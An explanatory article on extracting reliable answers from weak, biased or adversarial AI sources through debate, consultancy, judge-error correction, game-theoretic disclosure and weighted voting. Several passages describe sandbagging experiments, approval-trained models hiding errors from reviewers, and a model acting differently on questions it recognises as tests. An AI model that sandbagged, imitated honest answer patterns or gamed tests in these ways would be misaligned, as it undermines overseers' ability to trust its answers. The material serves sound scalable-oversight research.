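# Getting reliable answers from weak or adversarial AI sources

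## What counts as an unreliable source, and why anyone would use one

People who oversee AI systems sometimes need a correct answer from models they have good reason to distrust. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model small enough to run on a laptop, receives two statements about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The first, which is true, is that the policy restricted an existing market; the second is that it centred on exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model from Anthropic, argues for each statement in three turns of up to a hundred words a side. Gemma must then pick the true statement. Across a hundred such pairs, Gemma picked correctly less often after reading the arguments than before.

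Someone watching this exchange could ignore the arguments, or they could work out how the arguments mislead and how Gemma tends to be misled, and allow for both. The second option is possible more often than one might think, because a source that is often wrong still provides information if its errors follow a pattern.

A source here means any model or person that answers a question and may be wrong or dishonest. The judge is the person or model that decides which answer to accept, and is often less capable than the sources. In the example, Gemma is the judge and the two copies of Opus are the sources. Accuracy is the share of questions that a source or judge gets right. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing, or 1/K for K options. A score of 45% is below chance on a true-or-false quiz but well above it on a quiz with ten options.

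To measure accuracy, an experimenter needs an answer key, a set of questions whose correct answers are known independently of the sources. Programming problems and puzzles have the clearest answer keys. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems, where tests show whether a solution works, and 120 grid puzzles, where an answer must exactly match a hidden grid. Many of the questions people most want to ask a very capable model have no answer key. The usual plan is to train and study judges on questions that have one, then rely on them for harder questions that don't. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a 2023 talk on this research programme, Bowman called it an open question whether the judges' skill carries over.

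### Four ways of being wrong

Random error varies from one answer to the next and averages out over many answers. If a model is asked the same question thirty times, it may pick the right option eighteen times and spread the other twelve picks over the wrong options.

Systematic error recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question: thirty tries, and the same wrong option thirty times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate it from random error with a standard identity from statistics,

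error = bias² + variance,

where bias, on a multiple-choice test, is the tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is the tendency to pick inconsistently. They then averaged repeated answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, to a set of hard science questions. The variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in the average. The bias stayed where it was. Human judges have systematic errors too: in an experiment with 369 people, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side of a debate played on a known bias, such as deference to jargon.

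Shared errors are mistakes that several sources have in common, so the sources' agreement is weak evidence. On a test of Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general-knowledge questions with four options. When two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from picking among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't expose the problem. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which used a small set of science questions, most of the wrong answers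 that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared were answers that each model gave repeatedly.

People also share errors, but less than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, over 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three chatbots therefore provide much less independent evidence than three people.

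An adversarial source chooses its answers to lead the judge to a wrong conclusion. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from another model's verdicts, instructs a debater called Bob to do this. Bob must persuade the judge that the other debater's solution is right when it is wrong, and invent a fatal flaw when it is right. A judge who knew Bob's instructions could just believe the opposite of what he said, so a cleverer adversary would mix in some truth.

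### Why the kind of error matters more than the error rate

Four hypothetical sources each get 60% of two-option questions right. The first makes purely random errors, so it has a 60% chance of answering any given question correctly. Asking it each question 101 times and taking the more common answer raises its accuracy to about 98%.

The second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, where the true answer is the less familiar-sounding one. Asking it 101 times leaves accuracy at 60%. But a person who knows about its weakness for familiar answers and can recognise the questions that trigger it can get everything right by reversing the source's answers to those questions. The third is a group of ten models that all have this weakness. Their vote is also 60% accurate, but it is unanimous, which makes it look much more trustworthy than it is.

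The fourth source is adversarial. It answers 60% of questions correctly because it needs that much accuracy to keep the judge's trust, and it gives its wrong answers where they do the most damage. Its record doesn't reliably predict its next answer. For example, if the judge starts reversing its answers on some topic, it can start telling the truth there.

So an error rate of 40% can be almost harmless, fully correctable, or misleading. Hägele and colleagues also measure a model's error rate separately from the make-up of its errors, and note that one can improve while the other gets worse. In their experiments, the share of error due to variance grew as models reasoned for longer. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions a larger share of their remaining errors looked random, though that trend was noisy. This is fairly good news for anyone who plans to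 average answers, because averaging reduces random error.

A less welcome possibility is that training changes the kind of errors a model makes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, argues that training a model for human approval concentrates its mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, and the ones they miss survive. The result can resemble the work of an adversary even if nobody intended to deceive and the model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The error rate may also fall while the remaining errors become harder to find.

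### Why researchers use weak and dishonest sources on purpose

Most research on this problem falls under scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check directly. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Debate is a zero-sum protocol in which two sources argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), based on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

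Consultancy is the comparison protocol, in which one source, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it but hears no opponent. In the standard version, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Researchers use a weak model as the judge, even when better ones are available, mainly because it stands in for a human. They worry about people supervising a system more knowledgeable than any of them, when nobody can mark its answers. To study this problem with tasks they can mark, they have a strong model argue its case to a weak one. Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solves 62.5% of their grid puzzles alone, present solutions to Gemini 3 Flash, which solves 12.5%. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) pairs GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, as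 judges, with the stronger GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Every judge scored below the stronger models when working alone, so it could not simply solve the task itself and needed useful information from the exchange.

A small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person with less knowledge. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped their human judges but had no reliable effect on the weaker models. They mention one possible reason from earlier work, which is that judging a debate may be too unlike the direct question-answering that developers tune their models for. Applying results from weak model judges to people therefore requires further argument.

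Another reason to use a weak model as a judge is that it costs less than a person. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. Elasky and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive, and that developers usually collect them in advance, so by the time a model trains on them they may describe the behaviour of an older version. In 2018, Irving and colleagues anticipated the expense and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If they are right, weak judges will be used in real oversight as well as being convenient for experiments.

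Dishonest sources are also useful for testing the protocol. After Bowman's talk, a listener asked why anyone would make a model argue for something it doesn't believe, when science relies on peer review, where authors defend claims they think are true. Bowman replied that we can usually assume a person who wants to argue for a claim believes it, but that we shouldn't assume this of a language model, whose motives may be alien. Bowman thought a better comparison was a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect. By ordering a model to defend a falsehood, experimenters can produce a dishonest source whenever they need one and know exactly when it lied.

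The arithmetic of consultancy shows what such a test measures. Suppose the judge sides with the consultant with probability a, whether or not the consultant is right. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½·a + ½·(1 − a) = ½

for every value of a. Total trust and total suspicion both score at chance, and any accuracy above one half has to come from telling honest advocacy from dishonest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants, and became less accurate as a result.

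Elasky and colleagues object that making a consultant argue for a false answer makes consultancy look worse than it is. In ordinary use a model argues for the answer it has reached, which for a good model is usually the right one, so they let their consultant choose its own answer. The objection seems fair if the aim is to learn how much an opponent adds to ordinary advice, but weaker if the aim is to learn how the judge copes with a liar. Even then, an assigned falsehood is a mild test. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, whose developers had tuned them to be truthful, would drift toward a common position, so they required each to argue consistently for its own side. They also concede that fixed statements measure a protocol's average performance. A real adversary would pick the falsehood that the particular judge is most likely to believe.

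### Whether a judge's errors can be put to use

Crowd-wisdom methods get good answers from unreliable people. Averaging removes their random errors, and an analyst who knows the direction of the crowd's bias can adjust the estimate to correct for it. The central question is whether people who oversee AI can correct for a weak judge's predictable errors in the same way.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind briefly raised the possibility that human overseers may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and that developers could try to model these biases and correct for them automatically. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues put much the same question to psychologists in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Psychologists have catalogued distortions of judgement for decades, but they say that researchers have rarely applied this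 work to the open-ended feedback used to train AI systems.

One assumption is that the overseer knows the source's error pattern. A UK AISI post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, distinguishes errors whose location we know, which other methods may be able to handle, from errors we know only to be rare. For the rare errors, it assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without specifying which ones. A commenter asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no independent answer. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers to compare against. Those comparisons can help estimate ε, but only for questions where the extra effort improves the answer.

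The other condition is that the pattern doesn't change when someone uses it. A crowd guessing at a quiz question has no reason to change its guesses because a statistician corrects them afterwards, but a model in training might. Suppose a judge favours long answers and the overseer marks long answers down. A source that trains on the corrected verdicts will learn to write short answers, and the correction will then favour it.

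The judge's error rate can also rise because the mix of questions changes, even if its answer to each question stays the same. The post notes that the questions people normally receive may look nothing like those that trained debaters bring before the judge. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of ordinary questions and right on the rest. If debaters steer the argument so that half the questions reaching the judge come from that 2%, the judge will be wrong half the time, while its error rate on ordinary questions will still be 2%.

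How much of this to expect is unsettled. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, the write-up of a 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, describes two extreme possibilities. In one, capable systems exploit any gap in their supervision, and a correction has to survive the worst case. In the other, errors are stubborn but not deliberate, and a correction that works on average may be enough. Irving does not claim to know which is closer to the truth. In either case, according to the post on systematic errors, people can read the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, so they can at least see where the debaters are steering.

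## Testing whether a single source carries information

*Effectiveness of the forced-choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji offered him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect chose the wrong set every time, over more than ten rounds. Someone who couldn't tell the difference would miss ten in a row with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. So the suspect almost certainly knew which set was worth more, and anyone else could have identified it by picking the set he rejected.

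The suspect's answers were useful because they depended on the truth. In general, a source is informative if the distribution of its answers depends on which answer is true. According to *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a signal is neutral, meaning it leaves any prior belief unchanged, exactly when it is equally probable under every possible state of the world. A source can therefore be informative even if it is right no more often than chance.

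Bayes' rule turns the dependence into an update. For a yes-or-no question,

odds of yes after the answer = odds of yes before × P(answer if yes is true) / P(answer if no is true).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio (the next section uses its logarithm as a voting weight). Suppose a judge starts at even odds and a source is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. If the source answers "yes", the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the probability of yes rises to 80%. If a source that is right only 20% of the time answers "yes", the ratio is 1/4 and the probability of yes falls to 20%, so the judge should accept "no" and will be right 80% of the time, as with the first source.

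A judge should not always reverse a bad source's answer. Suppose a judge is 90% sure the answer is yes, and a source that is right 20% of the time also says "yes". The judge's confidence should drop to about 69%, but yes is still the better answer.

Accuracy can also overstate or understate how informative a source is when one answer is more common than the other. A source that answers "yes" to everything scores 80% on a quiz where yes is correct 80% of the time, but its answers carry no information. On a quiz where 90% of the statements are true, a source that endorses 45% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones scores 50%, even though each endorsement multiplies the odds that a statement is true by nine.

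### How much one answer is worth

Information theory measures the value of an answer in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. If the source is right with probability p whichever answer is true, then on average its answer supplies

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after a source with accuracy p answers. It is the same for p and 1 − p, so a source with 20% accuracy provides as much information as one with 80% accuracy, 0.28 bits. A source that is always right or always wrong provides a full bit, and one with 50% accuracy provides no information.

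The curve is very flat near 50% accuracy. A source with 60% accuracy is a fifth of the way from useless to perfect, but it supplies only about 0.03 bits per answer, roughly a tenth of what the 80% source supplies. A source with 95% accuracy supplies 0.71 bits. A source that is almost always right or almost always wrong therefore supplies much more information than one whose accuracy is close to 50%.

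### More than two options

With four options, the symmetry between good and bad sources disappears. If a source is always wrong, its answer rules out one option and leaves three. A judge with no other knowledge can then guess correctly a third of the time instead of a quarter. If a source with accuracy a spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, and all K options start out equally likely, its answer is worth

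log₂ K − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ (K − 1) bits.

With four options, this is 0.96 bits at 80% accuracy, 0.42 bits at 0%, and only 0.01 bits at 20%, which is close to the 25% expected by chance.

Asking an always-wrong source repeatedly can reveal the right option if the source draws each answer independently and evenly from the three wrong ones. The first answer eliminates one wrong option. The next has a two-thirds chance of naming a new one, so the second elimination takes 1.5 more answers on average. The third takes another three on average, because only one answer in three names the remaining wrong option. Eliminating all three therefore takes an average of 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 answers, and ten are enough about 95% of the time.

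This method depends on the source's answers being independent. A source with a systematic error names the same wrong option every time, so a hundred answers eliminate no more options than one does. The models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* often behaved this way. If the source rarely picks one of the wrong options, the judge will need many answers to tell that option apart from the correct one. And if the source is occasionally right, a single answer no longer rules out an option, so the judge has to count answers and look for the option that comes up least.

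### How large the answer key must be

All of this depends on knowing that the source is below chance, which requires an answer key. A guesser's score varies from test to test, so a low score on a short test is weak evidence of this. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, make this point about hearing tests, where clinicians had compared scores with the fixed rate 1/K for K options. They recommend the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible score under guessing. On twenty two-option questions, for example, a guesser gets between six and fourteen right about 96% of the time, so a score of seven is consistent with guessing.

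The table gives the approximate number of questions needed to show that a source scores below chance, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging one that is only guessing. In the last two rows, the test also has an 80% chance of detecting a source that scores below chance.

| True accuracy of the source | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 11 | 29 |
| Half the chance level | 23 | 65 | 180 |
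| Nine-tenths of the chance level | 620 | 1,800 | 5,400 |

A strongly inverted source is easy to identify, but a weakly inverted one takes many test questions to identify and is of little use even then. The overseer has to test each kind of question separately, because a source can be below chance on law and above chance on physics. An overseer who tests many topics also needs a stricter threshold for calling a source inverted, since some sources that are only guessing will look inverted by luck.

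Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether below-chance scores could expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Three small language models answered ten-option questions in four subjects, with 500 questions per subject. When told to underperform, the models still scored above the 10% chance level in all twelve combinations of model and subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, shifted its answers toward the letters E and F regardless of content, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

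The more specific instruction to pick the option least likely to be correct had a different effect. It lowered accuracy on economics to 2.4% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 3.0% for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance on these ten-option questions is 10%, so the models could evidently identify many right answers and avoid them. A below-chance score can thus be strong evidence that a source carries information about the right answers, even when each individual answer reveals very little. If Qwen's errors were evenly spread, its answer would lower the probability of the option it named from 10% to 2.4% and raise each of the other nine to just under 11%.

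### Correcting a judge's pass rate

An answer key can also correct the marks that an error-prone judge gives. Here the overseer doesn't need to know which answers are right, only what share of them are. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, s the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. In other words, f is the false positive rate and 1 − s the false negative rate. The judge's overall pass rate is

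p = θs + (1 − θ)f,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark other models' answers. In the paper's running example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the answers are correct, it passes 0.45 + 0.15 = 60% of them, and the formula recovers the true share, (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. With this judge, the uncorrected pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when fewer than 75% of its answers are correct and understates it when more than 75% are.

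The denominator, s − f, is called Youden's J. It measures how much the judge's verdict depends on the truth, so it is another form of the test from the start of this section. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that when J is zero, the pass rate is the same whatever the true share of correct answers, so no correction is possible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the estimator for judges that do better than guessing, and Lee and colleagues make the same assumption, but the algebra also works when J is negative. For example, if a judge passes 20% of correct answers, 80% of wrong ones, and 38% of all answers, then θ = (0.38 − 0.8)/(0.2 − 0.8) = 70%.

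The estimate becomes unreliable well before J reaches zero, because the formula divides any error in p, s or f by J. With the 90%/30% judge, a pass rate of 30% and unlimited answers to mark, Lee and colleagues calculate that a confidence interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 human-labelled examples. People could instead spend those 200 labels on marking the model's answers directly. By the paper's variance formula, calibrating a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers is the better use of labels only if its accuracy exceeds about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots' replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

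The larger assumption is that s and f are the same for the labelled examples as for everything else. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on it heavily. GPT-5.4 judged whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and the researchers measured its error rates on 164 pairs. It correctly classified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and listed the assumption that the rates stay constant as a limitation.

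*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting a judge's marks made a wrong conclusion look more certain. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (J = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's (J = 0.38). On the judge's raw marks, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. After correction with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval excluded zero by a wide margin.

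An alternative, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the average amount by which the judge overrates answers in the labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that it has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. A refined version, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead in Fiedler's biology test, though it estimated the lead at about 15 points. But the method needs the average overrating to be the same in the labelled sample as in the test, and that average changes with the share of correct answers. The 90%/30% judge overrates a model by ten points when half its answers are correct and by 22 points when a fifth are. An overseer who measured the first figure and applied it to the weaker model would report 32% instead of 20%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator avoids this error as long as s and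 f stay constant. The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether the overseer has better reason to think that s and f are stable or that the average overrating is.

### When the source responds

So far we have assumed that the source's behaviour is fixed. Suppose instead that the source chooses its answers to make the judge wrong, based on how the judge will use them. It will give false answers if the judge always trusts it and true answers if the judge always reverses them, so the judge will be wrong every time under either rule.

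The judge can avoid this by ignoring the source. If yes is true with prior probability π, and π is at least one half, then a judge who always answers yes is right with probability π. The source can also prevent the judge from doing better by choosing its answers with a coin flip. Every answer is then neutral in Milgrom's sense, and no rule for interpreting it does better than the prior. So π is the highest accuracy the judge can guarantee, and also the lowest to which the source can limit a careful judge. Wolitzky (2024) generalizes this in *Lecture 4*, notes for an MIT course. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing) gives them the same payoffs as "babbling", in which messages are unrelated to the truth.

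Some people who fake an impairment work out this strategy for themselves. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in earlier studies about 40% of fakers avoided the right answers, as Tsuji's suspect did, while 45–50% deliberately mixed right and wrong ones. The researchers then asked 73 people who used the mixing strategy to feign red-green colour blindness over a hundred trials. On the standard version of the test, total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. Some could still be detected from the order of their answers, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%.

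A program with a random number generator would leave no such trace. Llama's preference for E and F shows that a model can underperform clumsily, and Cacioli suggests looking for such shifts. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a follow-up to that experiment, acknowledges that a sufficiently sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer distribution of an honest one. Even a successful detector would only establish that the source is holding something back, without recovering the answer.

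### Informants with partly shared interests

Most informants are not complete adversaries. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's and whose claims the receiver cannot check. Economists call such claims cheap talk because lying carries no penalty.

For example, a contractor knows how long a job will take, but the client knows only that every length from 0 to 100 days is equally likely. The client wants to allow exactly the right time, while the contractor wants ten days more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the time allowed and the time it prefers. If the contractor always overstated by ten days, the client could subtract ten and get the exact answer. But a contractor who expects the client to subtract ten days will add twenty, and one who expects the client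 to subtract twenty will add thirty, so the client can't rely on any precise report.

A vague report can carry information even when the source has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a job could take from 0 to 100 days, and the contractor wants 10 days more than it needs. The contractor reports only whether the job will take more or less than 30 days, and the client allows the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 days. If the job needs 29 days, the contractor wants 39, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so "less than 30" is the better report. If it needs 31, the contractor wants 41, which is closer to 65, so "more than 30" is better. The contractor therefore has no reason to lie about whether the job will take more or less than 30 days.

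In general, if the sender's bias is b on a scale from 0 to 1, a sender on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them. With this uniform distribution and quadratic loss, that makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The ranges have to fit on the scale, which limits their number. A bias of 0.1 allows two ranges and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. At 0.25 or more, the sender can communicate nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

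So a judge can still learn something from a source that responds strategically, but only in coarse terms and only if their interests overlap enough. Knowing the direction and size of a source's bias may not be enough to correct for it. The client in the model knows both exactly and still cannot recover the number of days.

### Claims that the judge can check

It is easier to get reliable information from a source that can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places this case at one end of a continuum, where lying is impossible, and cheap talk at the other, where lying carries no penalty.

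Milgrom considers a salesman who wants to sell as much as possible and makes statements about the product that the buyer can verify. Suppose the product's quality is a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the salesman can show a certificate of the grade or stay silent. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would assume the average grade of 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. The average grade among the silent would then fall to 2, so those with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would do the same. Only salesmen with a 1 have nothing to gain from disclosure, so a buyer should assume that a silent salesman has a 1. Milgrom calls this attitude extreme scepticism and proves that the salesman's best response to it is full disclosure.

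The same reasoning would let a judge draw conclusions from what an AI system leaves out. If the system claims its program works and could easily show a passing test but doesn't, the judge has reason to think the program fails.

The argument holds only if the judge knows that the source has the evidence and could easily produce it. According to Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025), silence no longer implies the worst if disclosure is costly or the informed party may have no information. For instance, if half the salesmen have no certificate, those who stay silent have an average grade of about 2.6, and salesmen with a 1 or a 2 can hide among the uninformed. This limitation matters a good deal for AI oversight because it can be hard to tell whether a model is concealing a flaw in its argument or hasn't found it.

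Milgrom also covers a buyer who, like a weak judge, can take in only some of the available facts. The salesman then presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. In the experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), however, senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Another remedy, and the idea behind debate, is to add a second informant with the opposite interest, who has a reason to reveal what the first leaves out.

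### What must be known and what must stay fixed

To reverse a source's answers, a judge must know roughly how far below chance the source scores on the kind of question being asked. With more than two options, the judge must also know how the wrong answers are distributed. An answer key can supply these facts, but only for questions that resemble the ones in the key.

The pattern must also persist once the judge starts relying on it, and a small change can remove the benefit. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time alone and has a source that picks the right one of two options 20% of the time. Reversing the source's answers raises the judge's accuracy to 80%. If the source then starts answering correctly on one in eight of the questions it used to get wrong, its accuracy rises to 30%, and reversing its answers gives the judge only 70%, the same as working alone. If the source's accuracy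 rises any further, reversing its answers is worse than ignoring them.

People who oversee AI can keep a source fixed in some ways that a psychiatrist or a client cannot. They can stop training the model, ask each question in a separate session so that it gets no information about how the judge used its last answer, and mix questions with known answers among the real ones so that the two are hard to tell apart. These measures prevent the model from learning the judge's rule by experience, but it could still work out the rule in advance. A model that predicts the judge will reverse its answers can behave one way on questions it identifies as tests and another way on the rest.

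## Voting among several weak sources

An overseer with several sources can let them vote. If each source is right a little more often than chance and their errors are independent, most of the errors cancel out, and the vote can be far more accurate than any single source. Language models often do better than chance, but their errors are rarely independent.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet stated the basic result in 1785, and Laplace proved it formally in 1812. It concerns a question with two options, one of them correct, and an odd number of voters, so that ties cannot occur. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, set out its two assumptions:

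- Independence: once we fix which option is correct, learning that some voters got it right does not change the probability that the others did.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half whichever option is correct.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

Adding two voters to a group of odd size can change the outcome only if the majority was ahead by a single vote. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, and they overturn a right majority if both are wrong. The first event is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the second. With p = 0.6 that ratio is 1.5, so the extra pair helps more often than it hurts, and the majority's accuracy rises. As the group grows, this accuracy approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles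 near p, which is more than half.

If each voter is independently right with probability p = 0.6, a majority vote of three is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. With eleven voters this rises to about 75%, and with 101 to about 98%. Adding voters lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time. With p = 0.4, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three voters, about 25% with eleven, and about 2% with 101. Since a large group of such voters is nearly always wrong, it makes sense to reverse its verdict.

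Dietrich and Spiekermann think the theorem's conclusion is too strong. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the theorem implies that a majority vote of 100,000 people would be wrong about once in eight billion questions, and no real electorate is that reliable. They blame the independence assumption. They also point out that the theorem relies on an unstated assumption of sincere voting, meaning that each voter reports what it believes.

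### Weighting sources by their accuracy

Counting every vote equally wastes information when some sources are better than others. The likelihood ratio from the previous section gives the best alternative. If a source with accuracy p says "yes", the odds of yes are multiplied by p/(1 − p), and if it says "no", they are divided by the same amount. When sources err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Starting from even odds, the judge should therefore give source i the weight

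wᵢ = log (pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

add the weights of the sources that say "yes", subtract the weights of those that say "no", and accept "yes" if the total is positive. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982. Since it only applies Bayes' rule, no other way of using the same votes is right more often.

A source that is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and a source that is right less often gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as a "no".

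If four independent sources have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, their weights in natural logarithms are 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 and −1.39. If the first answers "yes" and the other three answer "no", an equal vote gives "no" by three to one. But the weighted total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 + 1.39 = 2.77, which means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of "yes".

Over many questions, an equal vote among these four is right 62% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. Reversing the last source and then counting equally raises this to 82%, and using the optimal weights raises it to 90%. The best source alone also scores 90%, because the other three together can balance it exactly but never outweigh it. The other three still help the judge decide how confident to be. When all the evidence points the same way, the odds are 81 to 1 that the answer is right. When the evidence from the other three all points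 against the best source, the odds are even and the judge should look for more evidence.

Weaker sources can also raise accuracy if there are enough of them to settle disagreements between the strong ones. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) discusses five voters, two with an accuracy of 0.9 and three with 0.6. Following one of the stronger voters gives 90% accuracy, and an equal vote gives 87.7%. A weighted vote that follows the two stronger voters when they agree, and the majority of the other three when they don't, gives 92.7%.

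If there are K options and a source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, its weight becomes log (p(K − 1) / (1 − p)), which is zero at the chance level of 1/K, so a source with 40% accuracy on four-option questions gets a positive weight. But if all its errors fall on the same wrong option, that option gets 60% of its answers, and a vote among many such sources will choose it.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove that the error of the weighted vote is at most e^(−Φ/2), where

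Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) log (pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Like the measure in bits from the previous section, Φ counts a source with 20% accuracy as much as one with 80%, and about ten times as much as one with 60%.

The bound assumes that the judge knows the accuracies. In practice the judge estimates them from an answer key, and a source that gets all five of five test questions right would receive an infinite weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the more cautious weight p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the share the source got right. They also give a Bayesian rule. If every accuracy is equally plausible beforehand, the rule amounts to adding one to the counts of right and wrong answers, so five out of five earns a weight of log 6, or 1.79. (Without an answer key, the judge has to estimate accuracies from the pattern of agreement among the sources, which has problems of its own.)

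### When sources fail on the same questions

Suppose 70% of questions are straightforward and each source gets them right with probability 0.8. The other 30% are misleading, and each source gets them right with probability 0.2. Within each kind of question, the sources err independently. Each source's average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's competence assumption.

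| Number of voters | Majority accuracy if all errors were independent | Majority accuracy with 30% misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% |
| 11 | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% |

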